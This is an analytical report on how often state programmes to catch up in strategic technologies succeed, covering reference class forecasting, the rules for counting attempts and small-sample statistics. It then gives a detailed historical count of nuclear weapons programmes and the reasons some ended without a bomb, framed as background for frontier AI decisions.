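# How often state programmes to catch up in strategic technologies succeed, and what this suggests for frontier AI

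## What a success rate measures and how it is counted

A catch-up programme is a government-backed effort, with a budget and a stated aim, to acquire a technology that at least one other state already has. Governments have run such programmes for nuclear weapons, space launchers, airliners, advanced chips and supercomputers, and some now run them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A few of the older programmes matched the leaders, others produced a working machine that was already out of date, and many stopped before they produced anything.

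The record of state catch-up programmes matters to any government deciding whether to fund its own frontier AI programme. It also matters to a government that has been offered something, such as access to others' models, in return for not starting one, because what it would give up depends partly on its programme's chance of success. The usual first estimate of that chance is the base rate, the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded.

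### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information that a forecaster may have. Singular information is about the case at hand, while distributional information, or base-rate data, is about how similar cases turned out. To forecast a new novel's sales, for example, a publisher could use singular information about its author, style and plot, and distributional information about how well novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky found that people favour singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

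Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take, even when their earlier projects have overrun. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. A building opens on time only if no delivery comes late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but if there are twelve independent ones, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 46%. A planner who examines the problems one by one tends to miss this. Kahneman and Tversky proposed asking instead how long similar projects usually take. Later writers call this the outside view, and the planner's own scenario the inside view.

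*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a case of Kahneman's. A team in Israel was writing a school curriculum, and its members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. When asked how comparable teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also judged this team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished after eight years, but schools made little use of the curriculum. Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the close match between the expert's range and the actual time was a fluke. He still defended forecasting from comparable cases, because a well-chosen set shows roughly where the answer lies.

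Flyvbjerg, who studies large public projects, turned this into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a reference class of past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Britain's transport ministry adopted the method in 2004. The overruns in its class of 172 finished road projects implied that a planner should add 15% to the budget to have a 50% risk of overspending, or 32% to reduce that risk to 20%. For rail the additions were 40% and 57%. When the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail figures to a planned Edinburgh tram line, the promoter's estimate of about £320 million rose to £400 million at the 20% risk level.

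*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies and found mostly favourable, though mixed, evidence that the method works. It beat conventional estimates for Turkish public buildings, but offered no clear gain for Icelandic roads, where forecasts were already fairly good, and did not improve the estimates for a large Danish project. Critics cited in the review attribute overruns more to complexity and honest error than to optimism, and some studies found estimators who were too pessimistic. Among 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some that were worth building, and a government that drops its plans because of a low base rate runs a similar risk.

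Nearly all of this evidence concerns costs and schedules in classes with dozens or hundreds of cases. State attempts to match a rival's technology are much rarer and differ from each other more than road projects do. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a broad class gives a better estimate of the distribution but may include cases too unlike the one being forecast. Cantarelli and colleagues report the same difficulty for rare types such as nuclear power stations, and for fusion plants, which have no predecessors, so forecasters have to use other projects of similar novelty. Frontier AI poses much the same problem, and people disagree about which past technology it most resembles.

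Kahneman and Tversky suggested a partial solution to the problem of comparing unlike projects, which is to compare a different quantity. For two unrelated products, the percentages by which development went over budget are easier to compare than the costs themselves. Similarly, a bomb programme and an airliner programme can be compared by whether each reached its aim.

Their report also gives a rule for a government that thinks its own case is better than average. The forecast should lie between the class average and the government's own intuitive estimate, and closer to the average the worse such estimates have predicted past outcomes. A state with more engineers than earlier entrants may therefore forecast a success rate above the base rate, but only by as much as having more engineers has helped before. Programme directors are poor judges of how much such advantages help. Flyvbjerg distinguishes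 honest optimism from "strategic misrepresentation", in which promoters understate costs and overstate benefits to win funds. A ministry's technology programme competes for funds as a tram line does, so its promoters have the same incentive.

### Three grades of success, and targets that move

The Israeli curriculum team did finish. Whether it succeeded is another matter, and the same ambiguity runs through the history of catch-up programmes, so one yes-or-no answer will not do. Three grades are enough for most purposes:

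- Reached the capability: the programme made a working version of the thing at all.
- Reached the frontier: the product came within one generation of the leaders' best at the time.
- Stayed at the frontier: it was still within one generation ten years later.

A generation here means what a technology's industry counts as one full step, such as a new manufacturing process for chips.

How much the grades differ depends on the target. A fixed target, like a driving test, does not get harder to reach as others improve. A country's first nuclear explosion and its first satellite in orbit are fixed targets, and for these, reaching the capability is most of what the government wanted.

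When the frontier is moving, a latecomer who only matches the leaders' pace stays as far behind as before. Suppose the leaders in some technology bring out a new generation every two years, and a latecomer who starts three generations behind manages one every eighteen months, which would be a remarkable pace. In six years the latecomer completes four generations and the leaders three, so the gap closes by one. Coming within one generation takes twelve years. If the latecomer then becomes slower than the leaders, the gap widens again, so a programme that reaches the frontier may not stay there. The most advanced chip in production is a moving target of this kind. A success rate for fixed targets is weak evidence of the chance of holding a position at a moving frontier, even when the same state and ministry pursued both.

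### Four decisions that change the rate

Once success has a definition, the numerator is fairly easy to settle. Most of the trouble lies in the denominator.

A success rate depends first on which attempts are counted. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts thirty-one countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and ten that acquired deliverable weapons, a success rate of 32%. The Belfer Center at Harvard, which published the paper, says seventeen of the thirty-one went on to launch a programme, which raises the rate to 59%. A notice of the paper on another site gives sixteen, or 63%. The 32% rate is the right comparison for a government that has only commissioned a study, and the 59% rate for one that has already approved the budget.

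Counting programmes requires a rule for when exploration becomes a programme. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, start a programme in the year the country's highest decision-maker authorised it and end it in the year that office stopped it. Where secrecy hides the decision, they use the year in which nuclear activity noticeably increased. These rules exclude Australia, which took part in Britain's project but had none of its own, and an Argentine episode of 1951–52 that ended with the arrest of the scientist in charge. Egypt is also excluded, on the ground that it never obtained the large reactors it needed. This exclusion is harder to defend, because leaving out a case that failed early raises the success rate. The political scientist Ariel Levite, whose longer list Jo and Gartzke cite, includes Egypt among the countries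 that tried and gave up, along with Canada, Norway, Switzerland and several more.

The second decision is how to count programmes that are still running. Medical researchers have thought about this more than political scientists have. *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* (Paller, Huang and colleagues, 2019) followed 113 combinations of cancer drugs from their first trials in patients. Two had won approval by the time of the survey, but many of the others were still in trials, and counting those as failures would give a misleading success rate of under 2%. The study therefore calculated a rate for each stage, using only the combinations whose result at that stage was known. Of the 113, 45 got past the first phase. Of the 24 with a known result in the second phase, 15 passed. Three of four passed the third, and two of three then won approval. Multiplying the four fractions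 gives 12.4%, about seven times the rate that counts unfinished trials as failures. The margin of error is wide because the last two fractions rest on a handful of cases.

A simpler method is to leave out projects too recent to have finished. *The endless frontier?*, a study of pharmaceutical research, drops projects that began after 2013. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) excludes programmes in progress and counts a drug as failed if nothing has followed a trial within a set time, which ranges from 360 to 900 days depending on the phase. State programmes have no such time limit, so a ministry can keep a stalled project officially open for decades, and the failure stays out of the rate for as long as it does.

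Abandoned programmes are hard to classify because a government may stop for reasons that don't show its engineers would have failed, such as an ally's objection, the end of a threat or a lack of money. Wong and colleagues count a trial that stops early for any reason as failed, unless it stopped because the results were good. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* counts medical failures separately from commercial failures, which it defines as drugs that nobody had developed further for two years or more. Both methods are defensible because they answer different questions. Counting abandoned programmes as failures gives an estimate of the chance that a programme, once begun, will succeed. Excluding them gives a rate closer to the chance that a determined state can build the technology, though it is probably still too high because governments are more likely to abandon projects that are going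 badly.

Some attempts never reach the record, and these tend to be the ones that ended early and quietly. Wong and colleagues warn that organisations tended to report only their successful trials, especially before a 2007 American law required registration. Paller and colleagues used a survey partly because journals publish few negative results. Secrecy keeps some nuclear weapons programmes off the record. Montgomery and Sagan (2009) complain in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* that programmes' start and end dates are ambiguous, and that scholars seldom check whether other dates would change their results. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, successful cases are so few that recoding a small number of events can alter a study's substantive findings.

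Gaps in a record can hide successes. When Wong and colleagues found records of a drug's phase 1 and phase 3 trials but not of phase 2, they inferred that it had passed phase 2. Their approval rate for all drugs was 13.8%, while the conventional method, which makes no such inference, gave 6.9% on the same data. For state programmes, the gaps mostly hide failures, because a closed laboratory is easier to overlook than a bomb test or a satellite.

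A hypothetical example shows how much the counting choices matter. Suppose there are eight recorded attempts that have finished, of which two succeeded, three failed and three were abandoned. Two more are still running, and four others stopped so early that no list includes them.

| How the attempts are counted | Successes / attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All finished attempts on record | 2 / 8 | 25% |
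| Abandoned programmes left out | 2 / 5 | 40% |
| Both open cases assumed to fail | 2 / 10 | 20% |
| Both open cases assumed to succeed | 4 / 10 | 40% |
| The four forgotten attempts added | 2 / 12 | 17% |

### What eight cases can prove

Even if everyone agreed that two of eight attempts had succeeded, a 25% success rate would be weak evidence about whether a ninth would succeed. Two standard tools measure how weak that evidence is.

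The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century, estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds after s successes in n attempts as (s + 1) / (n + 2). For two successes in eight attempts, this is 3/10, or 30%. The formula in effect adds one success and one failure to the record, and it follows from treating every possible success rate as equally likely before any attempts are observed. It is most useful when all the attempts so far have failed or all have succeeded. After no successes in five attempts, the raw rate is zero, which implies that a sixth attempt cannot succeed, but five cases are too few to show that. The rule gives 1/7, or about 14%. As the number of cases grows, the two added ones matter less and the estimate approaches the raw rate.

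An interval gives the range of true rates that the record leaves plausible. The statisticians Clopper and Pearson devised the usual one for small counts in 1934. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing AI models with few examples, defines it as the set of all rates that a statistical test would not reject, given the data. To find the lower end for two successes in eight, one asks how low the true rate could be before two or more successes became a surprise, with a chance of only 2.5%. That rate, L, solves

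1 − (1 − L)⁸ − 8L(1 − L)⁷ = 0.025

and comes to about 3.2%. The upper end is the rate U at which two or fewer successes would be equally surprising:

(1 − U)⁸ + 8U(1 − U)⁷ + 28U²(1 − U)⁶ = 0.025

This gives about 65.1%. So a class with two successes in eight is compatible with a technology in which nearly every entrant fails and also with one in which most succeed. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses binomial probabilities without approximation. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) describes it as cautious because it covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more.

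Twenty successes in eighty attempts would give the same 25% rate but narrow the range to roughly 16% to 36%. No class of catch-up programmes has close to eighty attempts. Small classes are also hard to tell apart. The interval for five successes in eight (63%) runs from about 24% to 91%, which covers most of the interval for two in eight (25%). If two technologies had these rates, that would be only weak evidence that the one with the higher rate was easier.

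The true uncertainty is wider still, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent and have equal chances of success. Jo and Gartzke record that Brazil expanded its nuclear work in response to Argentina's, and that the two countries ended their programmes with a joint declaration in November 1990. The table counts these programmes as two entries, although they are hardly independent evidence.

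### The coding rules

The counts for each technology follow the same rules, which borrow from Jo and Gartzke where they can.

- A programme enters the count when a government has authorised it and given it money. Committees, feasibility studies and speeches do not qualify. Where the decision is secret, the starting year is the one in which activity visibly increased.
- The first state to build a thing was not catching up, so it does not count.
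- A joint programme of several states counts once. A state that stops and later resumes with the same aim also counts once, with its latest outcome.
- Each programme gets the highest grade it reached. On a fixed target, that normally means only whether it reached the capability.
- Open cases stay out of the rate and appear beside it as a separate number. A running programme that has already reached the capability counts as a success on that grade and remains open on the others. Nobody can judge whether it stayed at the frontier until ten years have passed.
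- Abandoned means that the government chose to end the programme, under pressure or not, before technical failure settled the matter. Failed means that the programme ended, or stalled for good, because it could not make the thing work. Both stay in the denominator, with separate totals, so that anyone who prefers the other rate can work it out.
- Where a published dataset exists, the count starts from it. Where none does, the text names the cases, and a reader who disagrees about one can strike it out and divide again.
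- No correction is made for forgotten attempts, since any figure for them would be a guess. Most of the rates are therefore probably somewhat too high.
- A rate becomes a forecast for a new attempt only through the rule of succession, with the exact 95% interval beside it.

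## How many nuclear weapons programmes produced a bomb

Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Researchers who count nuclear programmes agree on these ten, except that older lists predate North Korea's tests. They disagree about which other states tried and failed, because a project that a government closed after six years can look like a weapons programme to one researcher and ordinary reactor research to another. Nearly all disagreement about the success rate is therefore about how many failures to count.

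### Counting the attempts

Bleek's thirty-one states include any that seriously looked into a weapon. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which takes its codings from him, defines three categories. A country is "considering" nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether acquiring them is possible and desirable, or build up relevant capabilities without a dedicated programme. It is "pursuing" them if it has an active programme to acquire weapons or to be able to build them at short notice. It "possesses" them once it has a deliverable nuclear device, whether or not it has tested one. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine do not count as possessing them, because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

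Published sources give either sixteen or seventeen as the number of these states that launched a programme. Sixteen has slightly better support, since Gudbergsdottir attributes it to the paper's introduction in an announcement by the Middlebury Institute, where Bleek teaches. The additional state in the higher count did not produce a bomb.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans separately arrives at seventeen projects. He counts only "dedicated" ones, which he later defined as those that followed from a clear commitment at the highest political level to produce the bomb, and excludes tentative explorations and diplomatic feints. Ten of the seventeen succeeded, a rate of 59% (95% interval 33% to 82%). The interval for Bleek's 32% is 17% to 51%.

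About 55% of the states that explored a weapon launched a programme (17 of 31), and about 59% of those built a bomb. The lower rate, 32%, is the product of these two, so it does not separate governments that decided against the bomb from governments that wanted it and did not get it.

Other researchers draw the line between interest and commitment differently. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divide the path to a weapon into exploring, pursuing and acquiring. Jo and Gartzke use two phases, having a programme and possessing a weapon, so they have no separate category for states that only explored. According to Coles, Dalton and colleagues (2011), in *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity*, Singh and Way's data begin in 1945 and Jo and Gartzke's in 1939. This probably helps to explain why Germany and Japan, whose wartime projects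 ended in 1945, appear only in Jo and Gartzke's list. Koch (2014), in *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, reviewed the start dates and changed eleven of the twenty-four.

| List | What it counts | States | Built a bomb | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleek | Explored a weapon | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Koch | Decided to start a programme | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| Jo and Gartzke | Had a programme | 21 | 10 | 48% |
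| Hymans | Launched a dedicated project | 17 | 10 | 59% |

Jo and Gartzke's table has nine states with weapons. The count here is ten because it includes North Korea, which they listed in 2006 as having a programme but no bomb.

### The contested cases

Hymans built his list from Singh and Way's codings, which had Argentina pursuing a weapon from 1978 to 1990. He removed Argentina because his own earlier study had concluded that it never had a weapons project. Jo and Gartzke keep it, as does Koch. They point out that the military government secretly began building a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. It also planned a plant that, by Koch's account, could have extracted enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. This evidence is consistent with wanting either a bomb or only the option to build one.

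Hymans moves Yugoslavia in the opposite direction, from exploring to a dedicated project, because President Tito directly ordered one in 1974. He suggests that Singh and Way classed it as exploring because the project never amounted to anything. Hymans's rule is better, because downgrading a programme for having come to nothing removes a failure from the count.

The third change was to add Syria, whose project became publicly known only in 2007. Undoing all three changes leaves sixteen states and a rate of 63%, while keeping his additions and restoring Argentina gives eighteen states and 56%. The rate therefore depends little on how individual states are coded.

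Adding a group of states matters more. Jo and Gartzke include Germany, Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and Romania, none of which is on Hymans's list, and Koch adds Australia and Switzerland. Taiwan has a stronger claim to inclusion than Sweden. Sweden's defence research institute worked on a weapon for years, but Koch describes the government's policy as tacit acceptance of a military programme, which falls short of a clear commitment at the top. Taiwan bought a reactor from Canada, built reprocessing facilities and dismantled them under pressure in 1976. According to Koch, its president decided to restart the work in 1987, and Taiwan secretly began building a small plutonium extraction unit before stopping for good the next year. Under the rule that a programme must be authorised and funded, Taiwan has about as strong a claim as Yugoslavia.

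Every state known to have produced a bomb is already on the list, so these additions are all failures and can only lower the success rate.

### The split at 1970

In Hymans's list, all seven projects that began before 1970 produced a bomb, but only three of the ten that began in 1970 or later did (Pakistan's, South Africa's and North Korea's). The 95% interval for the success rate is 59% to 100% for the earlier projects and 7% to 65% for the later ones.

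The intervals overlap slightly, but a direct comparison is more informative. If the start date had no bearing on success, the ten successes would fall at random among the seventeen projects. There are 19,448 ways to choose which seven projects came first, and all seven are successes in only 120 of them, a chance of about 0.6% (Fisher's exact test).

*The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), an essay in which Hymans updated his chart, adds that the general pattern holds under other codings. Whether it holds depends on which coding decisions are changed.

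The choice of year is not a serious problem. No project on Hymans's list began between 1965 and 1969, so any cut-off in those years gives the same split. The first failures, Libya and South Korea, began in 1970, so this cut-off shows the early record at its best. Moving it to 1960 still gives six successes in six projects before and four in eleven after, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance 1.7% of the time. Moving it to 1975 gives nine in twelve before and one in five after, and the probability rises to 6%.

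Changing the start dates makes little difference either. Koch dates Libya's decision to 1969 and North Korea's to 1968, which she calls a cautious best estimate. Using her dates moves Libya, a failure, and North Korea, a success, into the early group.

Adding early failures weakens the split. Germany and Japan both had wartime projects, which ended with their defeat. If both count as dedicated programmes, the early record drops to seven in nine, and if Sweden counts too, to seven in ten. The table gives the chance, on Fisher's test, that the early group would do at least this well if start dates were unrelated to success. Iran counts as a later state without a bomb in every row except the last, which excludes it.

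| List used | Begun before 1970 | Begun since | Chance of so large a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hymans | 7 of 7 | 3 of 10 | 0.6% |
| The same, with Koch's dates for Libya and North Korea | 8 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 1.3% |
| Hymans's list plus Germany and Japan | 7 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 5% |
| Hymans's list plus Germany, Japan and Sweden | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| Jo and Gartzke | 7 of 12 | 3 of 9 | 24% |
| Koch | 8 of 16 | 2 of 8 | 23% |
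| Broad list of catch-up programmes | 6 of 10 | 3 of 11 | 14% |

The broad list in the last row contains every state that Hymans, Jo and Gartzke or Koch include, except the United States, Iran, Germany and Japan. The United States was not catching up with anyone, and the outcome of Iran's programme is still open. Germany and Japan were not trying to match a rival's bomb, because Germany surrendered before the first American test in July 1945 and Japan only a month after it. The British and Soviet projects also began during the war, on Jo and Gartzke's dates, but the list includes them because both governments continued afterwards, when the United States already had the bomb. It also includes Sweden, Taiwan, Australia and Switzerland as early failures.

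On this evidence, early programmes probably succeeded more often than later ones, but their perfect record depends on a strict definition of a programme. The success rate for later programmes varies much less with the definition, staying between 25% and 33% in every row. The later rate is more relevant to a government starting now.

### How long it took

Hymans gives an average of about seven years for the successful early projects and about seventeen for the successful later ones (the durations in his chart average 7.6 and 17.3). Many experts expected later projects to be faster, because the science had become public and equipment was easier to buy. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find bombs difficult to make. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the American weapons programme,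 wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised society with enough determination could build one in under three years. The fastest of the ten successful states, the United States, took three years.

States that started later often had advantages that the first ones lacked. Hymans notes that most states that began their programmes after 1970 had already run at least a research reactor for years. The exceptions were Libya and North Korea, and both soon acquired one.

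Still, the seventeen-year average covers only three very different cases: South Africa took five years, Pakistan eighteen and North Korea twenty-nine. South Africa was quicker than five of the seven early projects. North Korea's start date is also uncertain. Hymans uses 1980, but if the project began in 1968, as Koch believes, it took forty-one years and belongs with the early group. The average is then 11.8 years for early successes and 11.5 for later ones, so the slowdown disappears. The success rate still drops after this change, so the drop is better supported than the slowdown.

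End dates are uncertain too, since a state can reach a working weapon by stages. Pakistan began its programme in 1972. According to Koch's chronology, it produced highly enriched uranium in 1983 and that year tested a device without weapons-grade material in its core. It could deliver a weapon by aircraft in 1986 and carried out full nuclear tests in 1998. The programme therefore took between eleven and twenty-six years, depending on the milestone. Hymans dates India's completion to the 1974 test, ten years after its programme began. Jo and Gartzke date it to 1988, after twenty-four years, when India had components ready for quick assembly. India called its 1974 device a peaceful nuclear explosive, so a strict reader could argue that the weapons programme was still incomplete at that point.

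For a latecomer, the median is a better guide than either average. The nine successful projects outside the United States on Hymans's list took between four and twenty-nine years, with a median of nine. The six projects that ended without a bomb lasted between six and thirty-three years. Three of those six lasted less than ten years, less time than India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea needed to build a bomb.

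### Iran

Iran is the one open case on Hymans's list. Its programme has stopped and restarted so often that sources disagree about when it began. Jo and Gartzke count one programme from 1974 to 1978, under the Shah, and another from 1984. Hymans dates the start to 1985. Koch counts a single programme from 1974. She writes that the revolutionary government all but closed it in 1979, revived it in 1982 and decided in 1985 to enrich uranium with centrifuges. She also writes that Iran's leadership suspended work on weapons-related technology in 2003 while enrichment continued.

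That suspension is a reason to code Iran as having abandoned its programme in 2003. But Iran kept, and later expanded, its ability to enrich uranium, which is the hardest part of the work to replace. Forecasts of an Iranian bomb have a poor record. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* cites an Israeli intelligence estimate from January 2013 that Iran could have a bomb in 2015 or 2016 at the earliest.

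In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites, but air strikes can set a programme back without ending it. After Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, Hymans was cautious about declaring that project over, because Iraq had rebuilt its effort after an Israeli strike in 1981. Iran has neither tested nor declared a weapon, and nothing shows that its government has permanently given up the option. Its case remains open as of late 2026, forty-one years after Hymans's start date.

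### The count

Hymans's list, without the United States and Iran, is the main count here because its test of commitment is the strictest. Nine of its fifteen finished catch-up programmes (60%, with an interval from 32% to 84%) reached the capability. The rule of succession gives a new programme a 59% chance. Iran's programme would raise the rate to 63% (ten of sixteen) if it produced a bomb, or lower it to 56% (nine of sixteen) if it ended without one.

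The broad list has the same nine successes in twenty-one attempts, or 43% (interval 22% to 66%). Of the nine finished programmes on the main list that began in 1970 or later, three succeeded, or 33% (interval 7% to 70%). The rule of succession gives 36% for these later programmes.

The table shows the main list with Hymans's dates. A successful project is counted as ending with its first nuclear test or, if there was none, its first operational weapon. The others end in the year they closed. Each end year is the start year plus the duration in Hymans's chart.

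| State | Start | End | Outcome | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (not counted) | 1942 | 1945 | Bomb | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Bomb | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | 1952 | Bomb | 6 |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | Bomb | 6 |
| China | 1955 | 1964 | Bomb | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | 1973 | Bomb | 15 |
| India | 1964 | 1974 | Bomb | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | 2003 | No bomb | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | 1978 | No bomb | 8 |
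| Pakistan | 1972 | 1990 | Bomb | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 1979 | Bomb | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 1987 | No bomb | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | 1990 | No bomb | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 2009 | Bomb | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | No bomb | 9 |
| Iran (not counted) | 1985 | – | Open | 41 so far |
| Syria | 2001 | 2007 | No bomb | 6 |

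## Why nuclear weapons programmes ended without a bomb

The six finished programmes on the main list that produced no bomb ended for different reasons. Yugoslavia's scientists never came close to building one. South Korea stopped under American pressure, Brazil closed its programme alongside Argentina's, and Israeli aircraft bombed Syria's reactor. All six count as failures in the overall success rate, but only those that failed for technical reasons are evidence of how hard a bomb is to build.

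The table sorts the endings into four groups. "Abandoned by choice" means the government could have continued without much outside resistance. "Abandoned under pressure" means a stronger state made the consequences of continuing unacceptable to the government.

| How the programme ended | Main list | Only on the broad list |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Iraq, Libya, Yugoslavia | – |
| Abandoned under pressure | South Korea | Taiwan |
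| Abandoned by choice | Brazil | Argentina, Australia, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Stopped by force | Syria | – |

Governments abandoned every programme that appears only on the broad list. Most stopped before firmly committing to a bomb. Romania fits its group least well, since its programme ended after a revolution overthrew the government in 1989.

### Technical failure: Iraq, Yugoslavia and Libya

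Iraq spent about a billion dollars on its programme in the 1980s but made no highly enriched uranium, the material its bomb needed. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* traces the project to Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, a half-built Iraqi reactor. Hymans argues there that the reactor posed no real threat, and that the attack so angered Iraq's scientists that they responded enthusiastically when Saddam Hussein ordered a weapon. They worked mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses a magnet to bend the paths of light and heavy uranium atoms by different amounts, so that a collector can catch the light ones.

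In May 1987 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the programme. According to *You Can’t Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of Hymans's book, Kamel abruptly switched it to gas centrifuges, relied on black-market suppliers and intimidated the scientists with unrealistic deadlines. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he began a crash effort to make a single bomb from a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied in the 1970s. The effort had made almost no progress when the 1991 war ended the programme.

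Iraq's programme may have been failing, or the Gulf War may have stopped it before it could succeed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, estimated in 1997 that Iraq could have built a bomb from its own uranium in 1994 at the earliest. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, judges that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon, and notes that the war was not mainly about the nuclear programme. A bomb in 1994 would have taken Iraq twelve years, less than Israel, Pakistan or North Korea needed. Hymans thinks the IAEA's estimate was too optimistic for such a badly run programme. He adds that the regime made its top nuclear workers stay inside their facilities as human shields when the American bombing began, which suggests that Saddam no longer expected much from them. This report follows Hymans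 and counts Iraq as a failure, because neither of its enrichment methods had produced usable material after nine years, but it is the least certain of the three.

Yugoslavia is the clearest example of scientists leaving or opposing a programme. By the time President Tito ordered a bomb, many Yugoslav scientists who had trained in North America and Western Europe had settled there permanently. Some who stayed in Yugoslavia worked against the project, including the physicist Ivan Supek, who became a prominent anti-nuclear activist. The programme had dwindled to almost nothing by the time it closed.

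Outside pressure, political choice and a lack of technical progress all helped end Libya's programme. In 1997 Libya bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant, along with blueprints for a bomb, from the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. Muammar Gaddafi gave the programme up in 2003 after years of sanctions and secret talks with Britain and the United States. When IAEA inspectors came to collect the equipment, they found much of it still in its packing crates. Libya counts as a failure here because a leader with a working enrichment plant would have had much more to bargain with and more reason to keep it.

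### Pressure: South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan both sought reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and said the plants were for nuclear energy. The United States did not believe them. Miller lists five countries (South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan) to which the United States opposed exports of reprocessing or enrichment technology in the 1970s. In every case it blocked all or part of the sale or secured stricter safeguards. South Korea gave up in 1978. Taiwan yielded in 1976 but later restarted, so one round of pressure was not enough to stop it.

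American pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan largely because they depended on the United States for their defence and on foreign companies for their power stations. Sanctions can cut off a reactor's fuel. In Miller's figures, thirty-one countries ran nuclear power stations but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on nuclear exports. South Korea and Taiwan began to build power reactors after they had started to seek a bomb, so defying Washington would probably have hurt them more as the weapons work went on.

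Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* gives a slightly different account. Van Hooft (2020), in *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, summarises Lanoszka as arguing that American coercion mattered less than people assume, and that an ally's economic or technological reliance on its protector did more to halt a programme. The two accounts overlap, since a threat to withhold fuel or loans only works on a country that needs them. Lanoszka also argues that deterring an ally from starting a programme is easier than ending one, which fits Taiwan's resumption of its programme.

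Neither ending suggests that the engineers would have failed. In a review of Hymans's book, the naval analyst Michael Chase names South Korea and Japan as the kind of country most likely to succeed, and quickly (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*). If he is right, American pressure removed some of the strongest candidates from the record, and the low success rate since 1970 understates a well-organised state's chances of success.

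### Choice: Sweden

Sweden had reason to want a bomb, since it was outside NATO and had no formal ally against the Soviet Union. It probably also had the means to build one. It began building its first power reactor in 1957, and its defence researchers worked on a weapon until the late 1960s. *Seeking the Bomb*, by the political scientist Vipin Narang, concludes that neither technical difficulty nor foreign interference held Sweden back (reviewed in Switzer, 2024). Sweden's leaders could not agree whether a bomb would deter an attack or put the country in more danger.

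Narang uses the term "hard hedging" for a state that faces a serious threat without a protector and builds up the ability to make a weapon, but lacks the political consensus to go further. He describes its position as "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never" (quoted in Arms Control Association's *Seeking the Bomb*). A hedger's programme can end without anyone deciding against the bomb on a particular day, so its end date is often a matter of interpretation.

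Brazil's is the only programme on the main list that ended by choice, though "by choice" somewhat overstates it, because the United States had obstructed Brazil's purchases in the 1970s. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, suggests that Brazil's need for a weapon shrank as its security improved, which is consistent with its 1990 joint declaration with Argentina.

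### Force: Syria

In 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a reactor of North Korean design that Syria had secretly built near Deir ez-Zor, in the east of the country. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* quotes Narang as saying that President Assad "came within weeks of the finish line". He can only have meant the reactor. Syria would still have had to run it, extract plutonium from the fuel and make a weapon. North Korea finished a similar reactor in the mid-1980s but did not attempt a nuclear test until 2006. The strike is therefore not evidence of whether Syria could have managed the later steps.

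38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) proposes force as the general explanation. Israel was willing to attack Iraq, Syria and Iran and bear the consequences, whereas South Korea was unwilling to accept a war with the North. In June 1994, when the United States planned to strike North Korea's reactor site at Yongbyon, South Korean President Kim Young-sam pleaded with the American ambassador and President Clinton to call it off. Fourteen years later, he told an American diplomat that a strike would have left everyone better off.

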